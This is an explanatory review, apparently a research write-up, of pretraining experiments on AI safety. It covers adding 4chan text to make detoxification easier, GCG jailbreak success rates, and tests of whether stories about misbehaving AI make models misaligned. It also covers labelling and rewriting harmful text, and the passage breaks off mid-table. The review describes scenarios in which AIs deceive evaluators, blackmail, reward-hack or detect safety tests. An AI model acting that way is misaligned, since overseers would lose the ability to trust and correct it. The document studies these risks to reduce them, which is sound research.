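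Adding 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general ability. The average score on eight standard benchmarks was 0.51 or 0.52 for every mixture. When Li and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The models also became steadily better at judging whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic as the share of 4chan text increased.

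The team fitted a separate probe to each of the 384 attention heads to look for a difference inside the models. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of very accurate heads also increased, which matters more because the steering method uses only the best heads.

In another test, Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to a probe's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and eleven for the other. Both lists also contain ordinary names for minority groups, so the directions may partly reflect which people a text mentions.

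The probes support the theory less strongly than they appear to. The confidence interval describes variation among the heads of trained models, and heads in the same model are not independent experiments. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the Markov-chain experiment, not in OLMo-1B. A more accurate probe shows that toxic and harmless text are easier to separate, but not that the toxicity direction overlaps less with other features. The probe comparison also used the model trained with 25% 4chan text, which was harder to steer than the one with 10%.

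### Suppressing the toxicity afterwards

Li and colleagues then steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity, using three steering strengths. For comparison, they tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a prompt that asked for respectful and unbiased output. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective API to score its continuations from 0 to 100.

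*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) uses RealToxicityPrompts, a set of fragments of real web text, to test for explicit toxicity. It uses ToxiGen to test for implicit toxicity because ToxiGen's machine-written statements express stereotypes about 13 minority groups without slurs.

The last two columns of the table show the model's loss, or average prediction error, on ordinary web text. This loss rises when an intervention damages the model's writing. Lower numbers are better in every column.

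| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
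| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

With no intervention, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic on both tests. This matters if a developer releases the base model's weights, because users can then run the model without steering.

Before steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text had a higher ToxiGen score than the clean model, but weak steering made its score the lower of the two. Its score fell from 49.5 to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only from 41.4 to 36.3. The loss rose by 0.03 in both. The steered 4chan model's result was also better than those of MEDA and INST, two schemes for labelling toxic text.

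Steered toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. The exact best share is unclear. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was slightly lower at 15% than at 10% (26.9 against 27.5), while the RealToxicityPrompts score was slightly higher (13.2 against 13.0). Two seeds per mixture are too few to distinguish such close results. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for the main comparison because it had the lowest toxicity after steering, which makes its ToxiGen results look slightly better than they would in a fresh test.

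With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan text improved toxicity scores by only about two points, and the loss was slightly worse. With DPO, the model with 10% 4chan text had toxicity scores 11 points lower than the clean model on ToxiGen and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, while its loss was only 0.02 higher.

This is the experiment's best evidence for exposure, because preference training is a routine part of building an assistant. Steering is less established. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of controlling models.

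But the DPO comparison depends on the preference data. Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated chatbot answers, and training on it barely changed the clean model's toxicity. Lee's team used pairs that differed specifically in toxicity, and they more than halved GPT-2's toxicity without adding any forum text to its pretraining. A clean OLMo model might catch up if its preference data also targeted toxicity. Li and colleagues did not test this, so their result may show that exposure compensates for poorly targeted post-training, which is a smaller benefit than they claim.

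### Steering at equal cost

The same steering strength damaged the two models by different amounts, so the steering rows do not compare them on equal terms. Medium steering raised the loss by 0.12 in the clean model and by 0.23 in the model whose training data included 4chan. Strong steering raised it by 0.28 and 0.61 respectively. The ToxiGen score of 2.6 therefore comes from a badly damaged model, since a rise of 0.61 means that the probability it gives to the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, to 54% of what it was.

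The extra damage is surprising under Li and colleagues' theory, because steering should have done less harm if 4chan text had made toxicity less entangled with other features. One possible explanation is that training on 4chan text made the activations vary more widely along the chosen direction. Inference-time intervention normally scales its shifts to that variation, so the same nominal strength would have moved the activations further.

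A fairer comparison uses settings where the models have about the same loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model scores 13.3 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88, and the exposed model scores 14.3 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, so exposure no longer gives an advantage. With lighter steering, a small advantage remains. The exposed model scores 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while linear interpolation between the clean model's results with weak and medium steering gives about 24 at that loss.

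On ToxiGen, the model trained with toxic text has a large advantage at either level. At a loss of 2.65, it scores 16.3, while the clean model scores about 34 by the same estimate. Under heavier steering, it scores 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scores 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

The two tests may disagree because of the data used to fit the probes. Li and colleagues fitted the probes for the attention heads on ToxiGen statements and probably steered along the directions those probes found. If so, their ToxiGen results show how well steering works on the kind of text the probes learned from, and RealToxicityPrompts is the better guide to other text. DPO does not use probes, and its gain from exposure was larger on RealToxicityPrompts. The case for exposure is therefore stronger for DPO than for heavy steering.

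### Resistance to jailbreaks

Li and colleagues also measured attack success rate with GCG, an automated attack that uses access to a model's weights to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. They ran it on 200 harmful requests against four versions of the model.

| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Exposure did not help on its own. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 92 requests against the clean model and 77 against the other, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of that difference is

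√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The observed difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and if exposure had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large in one direction or the other about one time in eight.

Strong steering also left the exposed model with a loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A damaged model may fail to write harmful instructions because it has trouble writing anything coherent. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would have needed to compare the models at equal loss and check how they answered harmless requests.

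### Toxicity or the style of a forum

The forum posts differ from C4 in much more than toxicity. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) presents the 4chan dataset that Li and colleagues used, which contains 134.5 million posts from a political discussion board between 2016 and 2019. Most posts are anonymous, threads average about 40 posts, and users reply by quoting post numbers. The board has its own slang, such as "anon" for another user, and activity rose sharply around elections. A model could learn to tell these posts from ordinary web pages by layout, vocabulary or subject as easily as by hostility.

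A change of register (the style of language used in a particular setting) could explain much of the experiment's results. A model trained on two very different sources has to infer which one it is continuing. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, in which a few informal sentences can trigger a "Reddit mode". OLMo-1B may have acquired a 4chan mode in the same way. If so, steering away from toxicity might mostly switch the model out of that mode, which would remove the abuse along with the slang but make abuse in ordinary prose no easier to control than before.

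Two of the results suggest that register is not the whole explanation. First, the head probes separated toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements slightly better in the exposed model, even though the statements are all machine-written and similar in style. Second, the prompt for respectful output lowered the exposed model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 24.8, while the clean model's score stayed at 31. The prompt's formal tone should take the exposed model out of any 4chan mode, but that more easily explains a fall to about 31, the score of a model without such a mode, than a fall to 25.

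Li and colleagues could settle the matter by adding the same amount of harmless forum text to C4 and checking whether the resulting model is also easier to detoxify, but their experiment has no such control run. A control would also address a smaller problem, which is that the models with more 4chan text trained on more text altogether, up to 25.7 billion tokens, because the amount of C4 was fixed.

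Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a control of this kind in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, which tested whether a gender-balanced corpus makes small language models less biased. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with an equal number of random sentences duplicated. This model lost as much language ability as the one trained on the balanced corpus, but its bias fell only slightly, so they could attribute most of the reduction in bias to the balancing.

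Existing methods can produce suitable text for a 4chan control. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite part of the same 4chan dataset, removing the toxicity and keeping any useful information. The rewritten text had lower toxicity scores than conversations the same model wrote from scratch. However, rewriting may also remove slang, so a careful experiment would include another run with naturally polite posts from a different forum.

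### Larger models and other methods

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the OLMo-1B experiment with a larger model. The original models are small and had little training by current standards. Longpre's models, from two years earlier, were each trained on about 185 billion tokens, several times as many as the OLMo-1B models. If larger models can represent rarer features, as the experiments on capacity suggest, they should benefit less from adding abusive text to their training data.

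Existing models offer some indirect evidence. Yang's team found that linear probes on all four models they studied could detect toxic comments with more than 91% accuracy. The largest of these models has eight billion parameters. There is no sign that the models' developers added toxic text on purpose.

Yang and colleagues also developed a more precise way of steering, which adjusts individual neurons according to whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and raised the prediction error only from 1.94 to 1.96. Ordinary steering along the probe's direction lowered toxicity only to 0.335 and raised the error to 2.72. However, the more precise method made the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share fewer words with the originals. These scores come from different prompts and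 a different classifier, so they do not show which approach is better, but they show that better steering can greatly reduce the damage without any change to the pretraining data.

The side effects of adding low-quality text may also change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large and well-trained models benefit from text that quality filters would reject. Low-quality text is not necessarily toxic, but the finding still suggests that the effect of forum text on a one-billion-parameter model's general ability does not reliably predict its effect on a much larger model.

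A developer can also confine the abuse to a separate model. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, a method that combines the predictions of three models as the text is generated:

log P = log P(base) + α [log P(expert) − log P(anti-expert)]

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The expert has had fine-tuning on harmless comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones, so a word that only the anti-expert favours becomes less likely. The number α sets the strength of the effect. With a small version of GPT-2 as the base model, about 4.2% of continuations of harmless prompts were toxic before the intervention. With DExperts, none of the continuations in the RealToxicityPrompts test were toxic, and 1.5% were in the ToxiGen test. The method learns from abusive examples without adding any to the base model's pretraining data, but running three models increased the time per continuation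 from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

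## Pretraining experiments with stories of misbehaving AI

According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model trained on stories about misbehaving AI may imitate the AIs in those stories, because developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant. Training on forum insults does not carry this risk.

The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) described the worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He called for experiments to measure the effect and for AI companies to act quickly if it proved real.

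The hypothesis depends on a model being able to learn a behaviour from a description of it. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, from the news site Transformer, gives a harmless example. A model was fine-tuned on statements that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent makes Pangolin. When told it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. The article also describes an accident at Anthropic, where Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research during training, probably because published transcripts from that research were in its training data.

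### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. The next stage, called midtraining, used 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions.

The team trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data with nearly all text about AI removed. Their filter deleted any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

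The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The documents describe an AI facing a dilemma, and it misbehaves in one model's set and behaves well in the other's. Other language models wrote them as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, film summaries and so on.

The team measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. In a typical scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The bad options are meant to be tempting because they would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

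Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios using articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 using a textbook. The synthetic documents were based only on the article scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The textbook scenarios therefore test whether the effect extends to new dilemmas. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option, compared with 50% for guessing.

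| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The filter's effect supports the hypothesis, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as stories about dangerous machines, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the stories alone. The misaligned documents had a small effect, which disappeared on the textbook scenarios, while the aligned documents had a very large effect on both sets of scenarios. However, the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on similar themes, so the textbook scenarios are not very different from the others.

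### The effect of post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. The safety examples mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. The team also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining or only in a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic.

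The next table gives the percentage of bad choices on the article scenarios. For the last column, the model received a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) describing it as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Training data | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
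| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned documents at the end only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The model with misaligned documents throughout its training was the worst of the original four before post-training, but afterwards it was better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. On the textbook scenarios, too, it made the bad choice less often, 19.0% of the time with no system prompt, against 29.2% for the unfiltered model and 24.6% for the filtered one.

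This is the best evidence in the experiment for deliberately including bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxic text. The size of the changes fits this explanation. With no system prompt, post-training lowered the rate by 24 percentage points in the model with misaligned documents throughout, by 10 in the unfiltered model and by almost nothing in the filtered one.

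Some of that pattern could arise because identical post-training pulls all the models towards a similar level, so the worst ones improve most. The models trained with aligned documents became worse by 4 to 18 points, as this would predict. But it does not explain why the model trained with misaligned documents throughout overtook the unfiltered and filtered ones.

The team also tested the models every 2,000 steps during midtraining, and one result is harder to reconcile with Li's argument. The misalignment rate of the model given misaligned documents throughout training fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, although the share of those documents in its data had not changed. Nobody had yet tried to train the bad behaviour out, so better targeting by post-training can't explain the drop. The team did not expect it and found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would account for it.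 The models also saw large numbers of multiple-choice questions for the first time in midtraining, so the drop may partly reflect a change in how the model handled the test format.

The result also rests on one training run per model, because each run cost about $35,000. The published standard errors, of one or two percentage points, measure variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, not variation between repeated training runs of the same model. The unfiltered model was also an imperfect baseline, because the team started from a checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained.

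The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. The team presented every scenario in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. This bias therefore makes a fairly well-behaved model look worse. Position alone would have to decide about 35% of the unfiltered model's answers, and none of the other model's, to explain the whole eight-point gap measured without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues describe the bias in their models as small, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

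### Why the timing matters

Models that received misaligned documents only in midtraining or at the end made the bad choice about 45% of the time after post-training, ten percentage points more often than the unfiltered model. The experiment showed no sign of this lasting harm in models exposed from the beginning.

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout saw the same 500 million tokens of them in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus another 5 billion in pretraining. Surprisingly, its misalignment rate was 16 points lower before post-training and 18 points lower afterwards. If the result is not an accident of the particular runs, the large early exposure to misaligned documents protected the model against the smaller, later one.

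One possible reason is that a model with hundreds of billions of tokens in which to learn about these documents comes to represent them as a genre separate from its general expectations about AI. A model that first sees them near the end of training has less chance to do this. This is speculation. Nobody has tested it by looking inside the models, but Tice and colleagues have released them, so other researchers could check with probes.

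Post-training lowered misalignment rates in the late runs by 23 and 28 points, about as much as in the model with early exposure, but the rates started so high that they still ended above the unfiltered model's. Developers care about the final level of a behaviour, so exposure helps only if it increases the reduction from post-training by more than it raises the starting level.

### What the helpful documents contain

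The aligned documents also discussed bad behaviour. The instructions for writing them asked for an account of what the AI did, why it did it and why it would not take the other action. In one example, an AI that checks code finds a subtle security flaw in another AI's work. Reporting the flaw will trigger an audit, which may also bring more scrutiny of the checker. The checker reports the flaw, and the document explicitly dismisses the idea of letting it through to win more autonomy for AI systems.

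The aligned documents therefore describe the bad behaviour and present it as the wrong choice. The misaligned documents cover the same scenarios and the same two options, but the AI chooses the bad one. Comparing the two sets gives a rough estimate of how much of the benefit comes from covering the behaviour at all. With the system prompt, adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the final misalignment rate by 24 points compared with the unfiltered model, while adding misaligned ones lowered it by 13. The misaligned documents thus produced about half the improvement that the aligned ones did, and a little over a third when there was no system prompt.

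Even on this favourable reading, a developer has no reason to prefer the misaligned documents, because the aligned ones produced a better model at every stage of training and with every system prompt. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks of general ability from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, but misaligned documents throughout training also lowered it, to 0.46.

The natural stories about dangerous AI were unnecessary. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI and added the aligned documents throughout training, the base model chose the bad option 4.2% of the time, compared with 9.2% when they added the same documents to unfiltered data. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models were close, at 15.6% and 13.2% respectively with no system prompt, and 7.3% and 9.3% with one. The team concluded that the small benefit of filtering did not justify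 the effort and the loss of useful text.

This does not show that a model can do without examples of misconduct, because the aligned documents describe plenty of it. Two other collections come closer to testing that. One was a set of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was a set of stories about a virtuous character represented by a special token. Most of these stories took place outside the high-stakes situations in the test. Adding them to the midtraining of filtered models worked much less well than adding the aligned documents. The absence of a tempting bad option may be one reason, but the stories also devoted many tokens to plot and scenery and resembled the test less. A cleaner experiment would use documents as direct and relevant as the aligned ones, but with no mention of the bad option.

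None of the four training mixtures reliably protected the models against later training on bad behaviour. When the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four became broadly misaligned. But after 728 million tokens of harmless training on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, their misalignment rates were roughly the same as after post-training.

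### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily to train models that reason at length. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* included it, using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice's aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

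On Tice's multiple-choice scenarios, the model trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. All three models did much better than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller.

The models did not rank in the same order on other tests. In chat tests, which included real conversations that tend to elicit deception, both models with extra documents did at least as well as the one without. Of those two, the model with aligned documents did better on a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, while the model with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human well-being. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, for example by trying to solve impossible programming tasks without cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

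OpenAI had no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes helped more. One hypothesis is that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needs fewer examples in reinforcement learning to learn good behaviour. This is close to Li's argument. It also agrees with the rough estimate from Tice's figures, which attributed much of the benefit to documents covering the dilemmas at all, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

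OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents teach models to recognise safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. Transformer cites evaluations of released models in which Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while its successor mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought exposure to such evaluations during training was the likely cause. Tice's documents are full of monitoring, audits and deception, so the same problem could have affected both studies.

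Later work suggests that what a model learns from documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign ships to trade routes. In some documents the clerks follow a charter of fair rules, and in others they maximise profit. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice.

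When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples that came after the documents with ones that favoured profit. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often when asked.

If this applies to misconduct, a few hundred later examples might override stories about dangerous AI in pretraining, so those stories may do little harm. Aligned documents may give just as little protection if post-training accidentally rewards the wrong thing. However, the charter is an invented and fairly neutral set of rules, and a motive learned from the whole web may be harder to remove.

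Baines and colleagues also found that models learned more from documents that included worked examples of a rule than from descriptions alone. They taught two of the charter's rules only through documents, without demonstrating them in fine-tuning. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and the gain shrank when the team replaced the worked examples with descriptions.

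Training on documents that explain a model's own rules has worked better. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes training on synthetic documents about how the model should behave and why. Anthropic reports that this training, combined with later fine-tuning, substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in tests where models act as agents. The result is an average over four training runs, so it is more reliable than a result from a single run. The results may differ from OpenAI's because these documents concern the model itself and give reasons for its rules, while OpenAI used stories about other AIs.

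A model can also retain bad behaviour that no longer appears in ordinary use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie a tendency to give risky advice to an invented token. Putting the token in the system prompt raised misalignment sharply, to about the level of a model without the intervention.

### The debate over filtering text about AI

People who favour filtering have two different reasons. Turner worries about propensity, since text that portrays AIs as deceptive may make a model more likely to deceive. An earlier proposal, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, focuses more on knowledge. It recommends removing documents that could teach a model how it works internally or how people detect and stop a misaligned AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research similarly argues in the Transformer article that an AI which has never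 read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that gives it away.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. For example, Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. The article also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which documents claiming that Claude engages in reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) made the model do it more. Even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour then removed most of the effect.

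Tice's results count against the strong form of this view, because identical post-training left a 22-point gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned documents throughout. OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning, and its results support the view for behaviour unlike the training documents. The AI Futures Project points out that if bad stories can make models worse, good stories should make them better, and Tice's experiment found this effect on the multiple-choice test.

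Others object that knowing about misalignment is useful. Raemon, a commenter on TurnTrout's post, wanted slightly superhuman AI to help people align much more powerful systems, and doubted that it could do so without knowing how alignment fails. He also expected a very capable AI to rediscover deception on its own. Turner replied that he wanted to avoid training models to expect deception of themselves, not to keep them ignorant of it. Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, doubted that companies would filter out every reference to misaligned AI, and noted that a model can understand self-preservation without any fictional examples.

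Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepted Turner's argument but worried that people would use it to silence warnings about AI. He asked Turner to say clearly that developers should change how they train models, not what people write. Turner added a note saying so.

The experiments give developers little reason to remove all discussion of AI in order to improve a model's propensities, since aligned documents worked about as well without the filter. Tice's test scenarios do not address the separate argument from knowledge. Tice and colleagues suggest adding documents in which AIs behave well, putting naturally occurring accounts of misconduct in context, and filtering selectively. For example, they say it may be worth removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help a model infer when someone is watching.

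## Pretraining experiments that label, rewrite or delay harmful text

A developer who wants a model to recognise abuse without writing it can label abusive text in the training data, have another model rewrite it with an explanation, or hold it back until the model has learned from safer text.

### How a label separates knowing from doing

The risk of a "Reddit mode" or a "4chan mode" comes from the way an ordinary language model predicts text, which Castillo and colleagues express as

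p(x | context) = Σ p(x | context, f) p(f | context)

where x is the next piece of text, f is the kind of document it belongs to, and the sum runs over all kinds. The factor p(f | context) depends on the text so far, so anyone who writes that text can influence it. Conditional training makes f an input. The model then predicts p(x | context, f) for whichever f the operator chooses, and the inference about f drops out.

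Suppose 10% of a corpus comes from an abusive forum and 90% from ordinary web pages. The next sentence is an insult 40% of the time on the forum and 0.5% of the time elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passage comes from the forum, given its text so far. The chance that the next sentence is an insult is then the average of the two rates, weighted by the chance of each source.

| Text so far | Chance that it comes from the forum | Insult next, no label | Insult next, label set to "web page" |
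|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Sentences 30 times as common on the forum | 77% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Sentences 1,000 times as common on the forum | 99% | 40% | 0.5% |

By the last row, the unlabelled model writes insults as often as the forum's users do. The labelled model has learned the same facts about the forum, but it doesn't use them when the label is set to "web page".

The constant 0.5% is a simplification. An ordinary page that contains forum-like sentences may be quoting a quarrel, and more insults are then likely to follow. Training would also include few examples of forum-like text labelled "web page", since fewer than one in a hundred passages like those in the last row would carry that label. But an operator relies on this combination when a user is hostile.

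A model may also learn to ignore the label. Castillo and colleagues show that a label can reduce prediction error by at most the information it adds to the preceding text. In the example, the label resolves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the source before any text appears, but only 0.07 bits once the context has made the forum 99% likely. A single label at the top of a long document therefore does little to improve prediction once the text has made its source clear.

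### The first labelled pretraining runs

Gehman and colleagues added labels to GPT-2 after its original pretraining, and this barely reduced its toxicity. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used labels from the start, training models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of varied text. The team scored every sentence with a classifier and put a marker meaning good or bad before each sentence. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, as expected from the arithmetic above.

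The team prompted the model with the good marker to generate text. In 4,096 samples with no other prompt, the classifier's average probability of toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Filtering out the most toxic documents resulted in the second-lowest toxicity. But the filtered model was less accurate than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the labelled model was slightly more accurate.

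Korbak and colleagues also had another language model spend ten rounds searching for prompts that provoked offensive replies. The labelled model's replies were up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's, but their toxicity was still rising after the tenth round. Labels worked less well when the team introduced them halfway through training, and even less well when only a tenth of the training remained. The models that started late saw fewer labels in total, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

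In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), the NVIDIA researchers Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues tried labels in ordinary words on larger models. Their MEDA scheme uses a toxicity score as the label, and INST uses a short sentence. About 4% of the samples in their corpus scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Under INST, they labelled nine tenths of those as toxic and about 31% of the corpus as non-toxic, and left the other 65% unmarked.

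On average across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST with the non-toxic label in front of the prompt lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 61%, to 0.14. MEDA lowered it by 54%, and replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones lowered it by only 17%. INST kept its advantage in a model with 8.3 billion parameters, where it lowered the chance by 69.5%, compared with 19.6% for replacement. Coarse labels worked better than exact ones. In the smallest set-up, MEDA cut toxicity by 36% with just two possible scores, but by 7% with the classifier's precise scores.

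Nearly all of the benefit depended on setting the label. Without it, the reduction from INST was 54 percentage points smaller, so the model's default behaviour was not much better than usual. Anyone who can set the label to non-toxic can also set it to toxic, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the label set to non-toxic, but if it publishes the weights, any user can use the toxic label to generate abusive text.

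Labelling improved the models' ability to recognise abuse, but by less than replacement did. On four tests of detecting offensive text, scores rose by 1.3% with INST and by 2.5% with replacement. In a separate comparison, removing whole toxic documents without replacing them lowered detection by 8%. Some of the damage attributed to filtering may therefore come from removing text too crudely or training on less of it, rather than from a lack of examples of abuse.

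### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with other treatments of harmful text to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two classifiers rated each document, and the team used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible.

They then treated documents according to their scores:

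- A language model rewrote those with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context and warnings. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into articles of moral education.
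- In harmful passages, the team inserted a special tag for potentially unsafe content at random positions, equal to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contained the tag.

The tag allows a method of generating text called SafeBeam, which uses what the model has learned about harmful text to filter its output. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. SafeBeam also computes the probability that the unsafe tag would follow each candidate. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

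The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the last test, the team fine-tuned the finished assistants on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals.

| Model tested | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After post-training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After further training on mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.4 |

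Maini and colleagues emphasise the fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. The models were almost equally safe straight after post-training, so the benefit was that refusals survived later training better. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, and the rest from the tags and SafeBeam. When the team introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, almost four times as high as with tags in pretraining.

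The team also added the treatments one at a time, without SafeBeam, and measured the rate after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
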